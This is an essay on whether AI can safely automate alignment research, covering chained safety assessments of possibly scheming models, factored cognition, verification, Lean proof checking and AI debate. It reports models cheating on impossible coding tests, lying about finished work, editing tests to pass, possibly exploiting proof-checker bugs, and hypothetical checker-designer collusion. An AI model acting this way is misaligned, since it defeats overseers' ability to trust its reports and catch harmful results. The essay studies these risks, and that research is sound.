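Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that using AI to do alignment research could end in catastrophe even if that AI isn't dangerous. They set aside sabotage by the AI and cases in which researchers know they have failed. They worry instead that everyone involved could honestly believe that a dangerous AI is safe.

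One proposed approach uses a chain of AIs, each of which helps people align the next. At each step, the researchers make an overall safety assessment by estimating the probability that the next AI is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, they deploy that AI to help with the research on its successor. A mistake in one assessment could therefore put a scheming AI to work on all the later assessments.

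Alignment is harder to test than capability. A capabilities researcher can train a model and measure whether it improved, but an alignment researcher can't safely give a powerful AI a real chance to seize control. The researcher has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the powerful AI. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Scientists have misjudged evidence before, as when 19th-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", an idea they gave up after experiments and Einstein's theory. In alignment research, such a mistake might not be discovered until a misaligned AI has been released.

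Training can also make the remaining mistakes harder to find, because it rewards research that looks right to human reviewers. Suppose a body of work contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 of the obvious errors but only 10 of the subtle ones. The work now looks much better, but 90 of the 100 remaining errors are subtle. Training an AI on the reviewers' approval does little to discourage the errors they miss.

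AIs may make errors that no human researcher would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file whose name includes "scheming test", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. AIs can also produce research faster than people can read it carefully, and future solutions might depend on arguments that people can't follow.

Even if every study is correct, people could combine them wrongly. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and it passes ten studies that an honest model would always pass and a schemer would pass half the time. If the studies are independent, a schemer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the probability that this model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption that lets any schemer pass. The probability that the model is scheming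 then falls only to about 9%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for research by AIs, because copies of one model share their training and so tend to share blind spots.

Current models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished 29% of the time. People can catch much of this today. Using other agents to catch it is less promising for now, because *Aligning Autoresearch* found that they were not good enough at locating cheating in research.

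Bowkis and colleagues say the failure they describe could happen, but they give no probability for it. Human researchers also share assumptions and overlook errors, so a humans-only programme could fail in the same way, though probably less often. Christiano thinks people can learn a lot from experiments and failures before the first attempt that has to succeed, and that checking research is much easier than producing it.

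Their argument doesn't support premise 3, because the research agents it describes could be entirely harmless. It gives some support to premise 2, because a weak AI could produce a convincing answer to the alignment problem without having solved it. The danger would then come from the stronger AI that people built next.

### The same skills make AI more capable

An AI that is good at alignment research will probably also be good at making AI more powerful, since both involve writing code, training models and interpreting experiments. The results can also overlap. For example, a method that lets a weak supervisor get the best performance out of a stronger model would be useful to any company that trains models. Critics conclude that automated research could speed up progress toward dangerous AI as much as progress on alignment.

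Christiano accepts that AI will speed up both alignment and capabilities research, but he thinks this undermines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly outpace alignment research. Suppose that at today's pace alignment would take ten more years and a lethal AI would take four. People would need to delay the lethal AI by six years. If AI made both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment would take one year and the lethal AI about five months. The lethal AI would still come first, but people would need to delay it by only about seven months.

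However, automation may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities research has more of the clear measures that make automation easy, and its mistakes are easier to recover from. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it might not get another chance after wrongly declaring a powerful AI safe. Carlsmith takes some comfort that cheating and flattery by AIs also hinder capabilities research, which gives companies a commercial reason to fix them. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power. He thinks safety researchers need not worry much about accelerating AI themselves, because companies already spend so much on making it more capable.

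In the example, if capabilities research became 20 times faster and alignment research only five times faster, alignment would take two years and building a lethal AI just over two months. The necessary pause would grow to nearly 22 months. Carlsmith therefore considers restraint extremely important even for a developer that has an alignment MVP. Every developer close to building a lethal AI would have to join the pause, and an AI that is good only at research cannot make them join.

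## Whether hard problems can be divided into safe parts

Carlsmith's alignment MVP is a single AI that does research as well as top human experts. Developers might not need any one AI that good if many weaker ones could share the work. A car factory makes something that no single worker could build, and most of its workers don't need to know how an engine works. If people can divide thinking the same way, each AI could be too limited to be dangerous while the whole group did work that would otherwise need a much more capable AI.

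For this to succeed, hard thinking has to break down into easy pieces, and harmless pieces must not add up to something harmful.

### Amplification on one question

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by dividing it into small questions and answering each one separately. Christiano based a training method called amplification on this idea.

Suppose Maria wants to know whether a heat pump or a gas boiler would cost her less over 15 years. She has ten minutes and several copies of a weak AI that can answer only simple questions.

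1. She divides the question. One copy tells her that a heat pump costs £3,000 more to install, another that a house like hers uses 12,000 units of heat a year, and another that a unit of heat costs 6p from a heat pump and 8p from a boiler.
2. She combines the answers. The heat pump saves 2p on each of 12,000 units, or £240 a year. Over 15 years that is £3,600, so it works out £600 cheaper.
3. Developers collect many examples like this and train a new AI to give the final answer directly. This step is called distillation.
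4. Maria starts again with copies of the new AI. Each can now handle a question as hard as her original one, so she can ask how her whole town should heat its homes.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post, writes the procedure in one line. If H is the person and A[n] is the AI after *n* rounds, the post's formula is:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

If Maria always consults three copies, the AI after ten rounds stands in for a tree with 3¹⁰, or 59,049, simple questions at the bottom. She never has to supervise an AI much cleverer than the group that trained it, and Christiano hopes that each AI will therefore inherit the good intentions of the one before. The short time limit is practical because developers can record what people do in ten minutes far more often than what they do in ten years.

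### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) divides the work by type of job. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and computing power. Creating new services is itself a service, so the collection could eventually do anything people want without containing an AI that pursues broad goals of its own.

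These services can be capable and knowledgeable. Drexler's example is a superhuman translator that knows a great deal about psychology, history and engineering. It takes in a text and produces a translation, and developers train it to do this well and efficiently. Time spent on gaining power would make it a worse translator, so training should discourage seeking power.

Drexler applies the same reasoning to Soares's example of a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer and steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments. He replies that nobody needs to give one AI the whole job. Separate systems could model cells, run experiments, review proposals and manage projects, while people decided how to spend the money and which treatments to test on patients. Regulators already require much of this human oversight.

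The specialised protein tools fit this picture. Drexler saw little reason to give a translation service the tasks of an AI developer, but the leading companies now sell general models that translate, write software and help to train their successors. Such a model remains a large, general system even when a user gives it a small task.

### People working ten minutes at a time

Ought (2018), a research organisation that studied factored cognition with people in place of AIs, built a program called Relay in which each person worked on a problem for a short, strictly limited time and then handed it on. People could organise the work however they liked.

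*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which 103 programmers worked in relay on puzzles from the website Project Euler, which need both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes to work on a puzzle before leaving notes for a stranger, who would continue it. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The players started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

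The players spent a combined average of 72 minutes on each puzzle, roughly what a single person would have needed, and solved 10% of them. The average is a little unfair to the method, because 15 of the puzzles had chains of five people or fewer. The players were also new to the method, and nobody ran a careful comparison with people working alone.

The longest chain had 41 players. One wrong line of code stayed in the program to the end because ten minutes wasn't long enough to understand the program and find the mistake. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. The same person made the most progress when the notes included a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole puzzle.

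John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and severe critic of factored cognition, heard from another participant that someone would eventually ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone. That account is incomplete, because in at least one solved puzzle the players built quickly on one another's work.

Relay players could see the whole problem, so the relay was a loose test of the idea. Ought (2020) later ran a stricter one. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations, while another expert added quotations against them. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if it accepted every step.

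The experiment covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. The group classified 55% of the claims correctly with no supporting argument, about as well as guessing. It classified 65% correctly with quotations alone and 69% with both levels of argument. With both levels, it accepted only one of the 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and other reasonable rules lowered the accuracy to between 55% and 59%.

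The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations seemed to support this because they called the activists "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the full review would have realised that they were immature adults. The judges failed because the clues were scattered across the review, and no short quotation contained enough of them to show what those words meant.

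### A million steps without an error

Dividing a task into many steps also creates many chances to fail. If an AI gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Voting can fix this. Suppose three copies attempt each step and the majority answer is used. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong on only about three steps in a million, and the chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to about 99.7%.

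The gain depends almost entirely on the copies making mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistakes, three copies are no better than one, and the chance of success is 37% again. Even if they share only a tenth of their mistakes, the chance of success falls from 99.7% to about 90%. Copies of one model have the same training, so shared mistakes are a serious worry.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. The best reasoning models of the time usually failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

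Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The copy received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the position that followed. A simple majority of three would not have been reliable enough, since at 99.9% per step it would get through the whole puzzle only about 4% of the time. They instead kept asking new copies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each copy is right with probability *p* and the required lead is *k* votes, the right answer beats a single rival with probability:

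1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

With *p* = 99.9% and *k* = 3, the chance of a perfect million-step solution is about 99.9%. Raising the lead to four votes would give the same chance for a billion steps. The steps have to be small, though. A copy that had to make 10,000 moves at once would get them all right only about once in 22,000 attempts, so the votes would hardly ever include a correct answer.

The system solved the puzzle without error. The model's mistakes were mostly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong in both. But a few moves in the full puzzle were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which tended to come from copies whose reasoning had gone wrong.

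This is strong evidence that weak AIs can complete enormous tasks despite being unreliable. It is not evidence about harder thinking, because every copy received the winning strategy in advance, and a short computer program could have followed that strategy perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy deliberately, to separate what they call execution from insight.

### Where the insight comes from

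In March 2018, Yudkowsky challenged Christiano to explain how work divided among agents could produce insight. He imagined clever agents who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working when the day ends. He asked how a series of these agents, however long, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without computing all of them. No everyday comparison explains the method well enough for someone to use it, and none of the agents would work long enough to learn the mathematics. Yudkowsky thought they could succeed only by blindly carrying out the steps of some larger program, in which case the program would be doing the thinking.

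Christiano answered that even people with very little time each would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. He expected experiments to show groups doing things that looked harder than Yudkowsky's example, though he didn't think anyone could run that particular test with the methods of 2018. The history of science partly supports him, since scientific knowledge accumulates even though no scientist lives long enough to rediscover all of it. But scientists spend years learning what others have found before they add to it, which the ten-minute limit rules out.

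Wentworth argues that people who have worked in ordinary companies know that most thinking is hard to divide into parts. He accepts that markets and production lines divide some work very well, and he is more hopeful about dividing mathematics. But an alignment strategy based on dividing problems has to work for every problem that comes up, and a single part that can't be divided is enough to stop the project.

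Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, replied that companies are a poor guide because employees have different interests, while copies of one AI might share theirs. But Wentworth had seen plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people who all wanted the company to succeed. A better objection is that a company has to train each employee separately, whereas developers could teach one model an elaborate system of cooperation and then use it in every position. This advantage helps with coordination more than with insight.

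Maria's three questions were easy, but she also had to know that they were the right ones. With an unsolved problem, finding the right questions may be most of the work. In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Claude had the whole problem in view when it made its main suggestion. A computer could check the finished proof one small step at a time, but as far as anyone can tell, the work of discovering it was much harder to divide.

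Supporters of factored cognition answer that choosing how to divide a problem is itself a problem that a group can divide. Meyerson and colleagues tried this on multiplying long numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest pieces. The early results were promising, but people worked out how to split up multiplication centuries ago, and the models were trained on text that explains the method. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided, or can be divided only in ways that nobody could feasibly find.

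If the hard thinking goes into choosing how to divide the problem, the group needs at least one strong member, and premise 3 applies to that member. A person could do this instead, which would be safer, but the group could then solve only problems that people know how to divide.

### Harmless parts in a dangerous whole

Even if the pieces can be small, Yudkowsky doubted that their good intentions would carry over to the whole. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's story of the Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers letters in Chinese by following rules. The person's kindness doesn't affect the replies, because the person doesn't understand them. Similarly, the copies that moved the disks didn't know the purpose of their work. Copies like these could design a weapon in small steps, and none of them would know enough to object.

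Meyerson and colleagues see the same lack of information as a safety advantage. A copy given only one step has little it could use to plot, developers can inspect everything it receives and sends, and independent copies would find it hard to conspire. These protections work well against a treacherous copy but do little to prevent a harmful result that no copy intends.

A system can choose a deceptive plan even if none of its parts aims to deceive anyone. Suppose one AI proposes 1,000 ways to win support for a new law, another predicts how well each will work, and a program picks the one with the best prediction. If each proposal has a 0.1% chance of involving a clever deception, and clever deceptions work best, there is a 63% chance that the list will include at least one and that the program will choose it. Voting filters out rare outputs, but a search for the best result selects them when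 they score highest, and the very hard tasks in premise 3 call for search.

This is Soares's point about plans, and it applies to a loop of people and AIs even if nothing inside the loop is dangerous. Wentworth describes how the same problem can arise without an explicit search. One AI in a huge tree of questions returns an urgent and persuasive message for the person at the top. Each AI above it decides what to pass on, and is more likely to pass on a persuasive message than a dull one. The message that reaches the top may be the one out of millions that the AIs were most likely to pass on, whether or not it is true.

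Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can together carry out a harmful search, and he never claimed that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He planned to start with agents that do no dangerous optimisation and combine them only in ways that add ability without introducing such optimisation, but he considered how to do this an unsolved problem. Drexler also wants more research on when groups of services might start to behave like an agent, and notes that the organisations using them may pursue power anyway. His main safeguard is to keep people in charge of strategy. In the law example, somebody could read the chosen proposal and reject it, provided they could recognise the deception.

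Yudkowsky also questioned whether the parts in Christiano's scheme would be weak, because an AI that imitates a person faithfully for a whole day needs all of that person's abilities, and probably more. He pointed out that people are much cleverer than a pocket calculator but still need pencil and paper to imitate one. Christiano replied that he didn't need perfect imitation, and that he wanted any mistakes to make the system less competent without making it hostile. The Hanoi result suggests that quite small models are enough for routine steps, but nobody has shown the same for steps that require judgement.

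### Agent teams in 2026

By 2026 developers routinely ran AI agents in teams, so there is now some evidence about how dividing problems works in practice. The Google DeepMind agents that proved a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, one of the strongest models in the world. Anthropic's nine automated alignment researchers were copies of one strong model, and each proposed and tested its own ideas.

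In both cases, the developers ran many copies of a model that could already do research, rather than combining poor researchers into a great one. Some of the year's most impressive mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also didn't require dividing the problem into many parts. So far, dividing problems has done more to extend what strong models can do than to make them unnecessary.

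This may reflect developers' priorities more than what is possible. They wanted results quickly, and few have seriously tried to do frontier research with models deliberately kept small and not shown the larger task. Such a project would start at a disadvantage, since voting multiplies the computation needed for every step and isolated agents can't learn from one another. Christiano himself thought that a safe method ten times slower than its competitors would have almost no chance.

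Dividing work among copies of a model weakens the pessimistic argument only if useful work divides more easily than dangerous work. If nine copies together can do what one can't, models working as a team could help end the acute risk period while being less capable than a model working alone would have to be. But less capable models could also do great harm as a team, because hacking and persuasion include many small jobs that agents can share.

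## Whether people can check results they could not have found

Whether one AI or a team does the work, people can examine the result before anyone uses it. If they could reliably spot a harmful result, they might get useful work out of an AI they didn't fully trust. Yudkowsky denies this would work for a pivotal act.

### The coupling of usefulness and danger

People haven't ended the acute risk period themselves, so the AI has to contribute something they don't know, at least that some set of actions would lead to the result they want. Yudkowsky argues that if people don't know enough to find those actions, they also don't know enough to work out all their effects. An AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than humans in the field those plans cover. He therefore thinks that if an output could save the world, people couldn't make it safe by checking it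 first.

He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the 13th century. They could study every part and still not see why cold air comes out, because they don't know how a gas's temperature changes with its pressure. A harmful design could likewise depend on something people haven't discovered yet.

The argument's weak step is inferring that people can't judge a result because they couldn't have found it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second by multiplying. Even the medieval builders could check one thing about a finished air conditioner by running it and feeling whether the air was cool.

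But a correct result, one that does what somebody asked for, can still have disastrous effects when used. A fast general method for recovering the primes would pass the multiplication test every time, but it would also break much of the encryption that protects the internet. True answers can also mislead the people who check them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an overseer may reach the right verdict on a claim while the AI's choice of evidence steers how they interpret it.

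### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth, the critic of factored cognition, thinks people are wrong to assume that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. The assumption often comes from computer science, where most experts believe that many problems in a class called NP have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so Wentworth says this only shows that checking is easier than finding for problems of that kind.

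He gives an example in which finding a result is easier than checking one. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

A critic replied that people can refuse any program they can't follow and ask for a simpler one. They can also ask for evidence. For example, if somebody multiplies two large primes and presents only the product, it's very hard to confirm that the number has exactly two prime factors, but it's easy if they also provide the primes. An AI could do the extra work of making its results checkable, as long as a checkable version exists and is still good enough for the task.

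Wentworth worries that the AI may be looking for results that fool both the checking method and the person using it. He also thinks that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The critic answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that a reasonable chance of catching a fraud is enough to make delegation useful. Such a chance is enough for most work, but a pivotal act is closer to Wentworth's case because one missed flaw could be fatal.

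The two also disagreed about whether people can recognise a flaw once somebody points it out. The critic asked for an example of a security flaw that people would struggle to recognise even then. Wentworth answered that people wouldn't usually notice such examples, so a lack of known ones proves little, and suggested looking for them in a contest for deliberately obscure code. The critic had already looked at entries in a similar contest, for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and had found the tricks easy to recognise once explained. The critic also suggested looking at cases where a flaw is exposed even if nobody had recognised it, such as a successful attack on a program.

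This exchange helps explain why safety is harder to check than correctness. An AI can show that a number has a factor by producing the factor. No single piece of evidence can show that a plan has no disastrous side effects, because the AI would have to rule out every one. Fixing flaws as they are found doesn't establish that none remain.

### From formal proofs to philosophy

How much easier it is to check a result than to find it depends on the field. Formal proofs are the best case, because a computer checks every step and people only have to understand what the theorem says.

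Software tests are quick and easy to run, but they cover a tiny share of the inputs a program might receive. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a million tests leave nearly all of them untried. An AI may also tamper with the tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that when developers set up training for software engineering slightly wrong, AI systems often edit the tests to make them always pass.

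Experiments are slower, and they test only what somebody thought to test. A laboratory can show that a new protein sticks to its target without showing what the protein would do in a human body after ten years. Physics calculations with a definite answer are easier to check, but *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that they come late in research. Somebody first has to construct a theory, ask the right questions about it and turn those questions into calculations.

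Long-term plans are much harder to check. Nobody can run the next 20 years twice to compare two strategies for governing AI, and by the time the results are known, people have already lived with the consequences.

Philosophical questions may never have an answer that everybody accepts. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models debated subjective questions, where nobody could measure the judge's accuracy. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge's described character over the one that matched their own prior beliefs. When they took turns, the judge favoured whichever model spoke second.

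The tasks that might end the acute risk period fall at different points in this order. Engineers could test a tamper-resistant chip by attacking it. They could test parts of a nanomachine in a laboratory, but not its release into the open air. The coupling argument is therefore strongest for sudden, large actions in the outside world, and weakest for tasks that people can divide into testable products.

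### How much an accepted answer is worth

Even a good checker can accept mostly wrong answers if right answers are rare. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 candidate answers to hard questions, and 1% of them are right. A checker that accepts 99% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones would accept 99 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so only one in six accepted answers would be right.

| | Number of answers | Accepted |
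|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 99 |
| Wrong | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 594 |

Only 99 of the 594 accepted answers are right, or one in six. In general, if *r* is the share of candidates that are right, *a* the chance of accepting a right answer and *b* the chance of accepting a wrong one, then:

share of accepted answers that are right = ra ÷ (ra + (1 − r)b)

If the checker instead accepts only one in a million wrong answers, it will let through about 0.01 wrong answers on average, and 99.99% of the accepted answers will be right. Making *b* small matters far more here than making *a* large. A checker that accepted only half of the right answers but almost none of the wrong ones would be much more useful than the one in the table.

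Additional checkers help if their mistakes are independent. If a second checker has the same error rates as the one in the table, and people use only answers that both accept, about 80% of those answers will be right. Adding a third such checker raises the share to nearly 99%. If all three miss the same errors, though, the share stays at one in six.

A checker also helps an AI find answers. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* shows that even in very simple settings, access to a checker can make an intractable text-generation problem tractable. This is useful if the checker is reliable, but the AI searches for answers the checker accepts, which may not be correct.

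The table assumes that the AI doesn't adapt to the checker. But an AI could keep submitting different wrong answers to the same question until one passes. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Even if the checker accepts only one wrong answer in a million, an AI that can try a million has a 63% chance of getting one accepted. If the AI can learn what kind of mistake the checker misses, it needs far fewer attempts.

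Training on accepted answers makes this worse. With the checker in the table, five out of every six rewards would go to wrong answers, so the AI would learn to produce more of whatever made those answers convincing, even if it didn't want to deceive anyone. The misleading safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about would be one example.

People can also mistakenly reject right answers. If an expert's reference answer is wrong, an AI trained against it loses reward for being right and can gain reward by repeating the expert's mistake. Unclear questions can also make it difficult to decide what counts as a correct answer. Chandra and colleagues chose 50 physics questions because their answers were easy to check, but found after their final runs that two hadn't fully specified which conventions to use. Their grading key therefore allows for the different choices the AIs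 made.

### Machine-checked proof as a safeguard

OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts show both the need for formal checking and its limits. OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch. The three withdrawals don't establish the overall error rate, because mathematicians had had only a day to check the manuscripts.

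About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning to use Lean. Lean would have rejected a proof with an invalid step of this kind, however convincing it looked.

A Lean proof establishes only its formal statement, which may differ from what the reader has in mind. The post gives a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is at least 3. The attempt looks right but is false, because whole numbers in Lean include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, although nobody could prove it.

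Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper.

Checking a statement usually takes much less work than checking its proof, but it can still take a long time. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. As of November, one blogger hadn't met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the catalogue's most unusual groups.

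The written explanation and the formal proof can also differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the version Lean checked. The mismatch matters a great deal to somebody who wants to learn the method from the written proof and use it elsewhere, though little to somebody who only needs to know whether the formal theorem is true.

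The checker itself can have faults. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof passed both Lean's official checker and a week-old version of an independent one. The two programs had unrelated bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report about the independent checker's bug. A search for proofs that checkers will accept can thus defeat two checkers that would seldom fail together by chance.

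Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report, and they have since made such failures much less likely. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that users can run on the same proof. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that, given standard assumptions about set theory, it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. Bugs could remain in the software that runs it, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. The main difficulty now is that some AI-written proofs run to tens of millions of lines, which the separate checkers can't yet handle.

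This kind of checking is also useful outside mathematics. For example, engineers can state that a program never reveals a password and have an AI prove it. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the team behind seL4, system software that was proven correct, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program. AI can now do much of that work. In theory, once the statement is right, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

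Formal proof is the clearest exception to the coupling argument, since a person can safely rely on a proof from an AI they don't trust. But nobody knows how to write "this plan will not lead to the death or disempowerment of humanity" as a formal statement. A proof about a machine or a program also depends on a description of the physical world, which may leave out an effect that matters.

### Using one AI to criticise another

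Where people can't write a formal statement, they might still use AIs to help them check results. In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two strong AIs argue about an answer and a person judges who won. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole argument, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a small point.

Suppose one AI writes a large piece of software and a second one reviews it. The reviewer says a function gives the wrong result. The author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that uses a standard library. They turn out to disagree about which version of the library the company has installed, and the judge can look that up in a minute. If an argument has about a million steps, the debaters need to halve it only 20 times to reach a single step.

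Debate also helps with the kind of claim that is hardest to check, such as the claim that a program has no flaws. An AI can't simply hand over proof of this, but its opponent in the debate has a reason to find a flaw and point it out.

Debate works only if the opponent can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. A dishonest debater can divide an easy question so that neither side knows where the mistake is, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a quick test can show both debaters that the product of two very large primes isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. If just one range contains a factor, a guess has a 10% chance of being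 right, and the dishonest debater can then divide the chosen range into ten again. Arguments like this also arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones. An estimator, Bob, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

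In the example with the primes, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten statements is false but he doesn't know which, so each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know either, so whichever statement she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she again hides the flaw among ten smaller claims, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice's reward depends on how large an error she can identify, so she gains very little by hiding a flaw where neither of them can find it.

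Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can always win this game if she can divide her argument into claims that she can answer and that robustly support it. They also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is obfuscated, using computation comparable to hers.

The proofs assume that the question has a proof people could check in small pieces, that people judge the smallest pieces correctly, and that the AI knows the answer to every smaller question that comes up. They also assume that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion much. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. If nine of the 40 actually showed the opposite, a majority would still favour the drug, so the argument is fairly stable. An argument with 100 steps that must all hold is much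 less stable.

The method tends to reject honest arguments that are unstable. This is safer than accepting dishonest ones, but it could rule out the new ideas people consulted the AI to find.

The guarantee about training is even more demanding. It ensures that Alice answers at least 95% of questions correctly only if the theorem's assumptions fail on no more than a tiny share of them. With the stability of the drug example and ten levels of smaller claims, that share is 0.01 ÷ 4¹¹, or about one question in 400 million. Debate might work well under looser conditions, but this theorem doesn't show that it would. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors later found and corrected the error.

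These requirements bring back part of Wentworth's objection. As *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains, research on supervising more capable AIs generally assumes that the problem's structure gives people some way to certify the AI's answer. Mathematical problems often have such a structure, but nobody has shown that a plan for preventing other developers from building a lethal AI does.

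Experiments with real judges have been modestly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41% before a debate to 58% afterwards, but weaker AI models acting as judges didn't benefit. This shows that people can learn something from a debate between AIs, but 58% is far below the reliability they would need before using a result that could kill them if it were wrong.

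Yudkowsky also objects that the AIs might cooperate. If one AI designs a nanomachine and another checks it, the checker might approve a harmful design in return for a share of whatever the designer gains. The rules of debate discourage this, because one side's gain is the other's loss. But that protects people only if the debaters care more about winning than about what happens once somebody uses the result.

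## Proposals for capable systems that do not act

Debate is a way to get honest answers from an AI that might prefer to mislead people. Some researchers would rather build an AI with no preference about what people do with its answers. The AI would leave every action to people, who could consult it on very hard problems without first giving it the right goals.

### Tools, oracles and proofs

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI in 2012 for neglecting systems that do not act. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* repeats his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but leaves the driving to him. According to his definitions in *Tools versus agents*, a "tool" and an "agent" both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows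 the user what it found, including some alternatives. If asked to prevent human suffering, either might identify both killing everyone and curing all diseases as options, but a person reading the tool's list could choose the cures.

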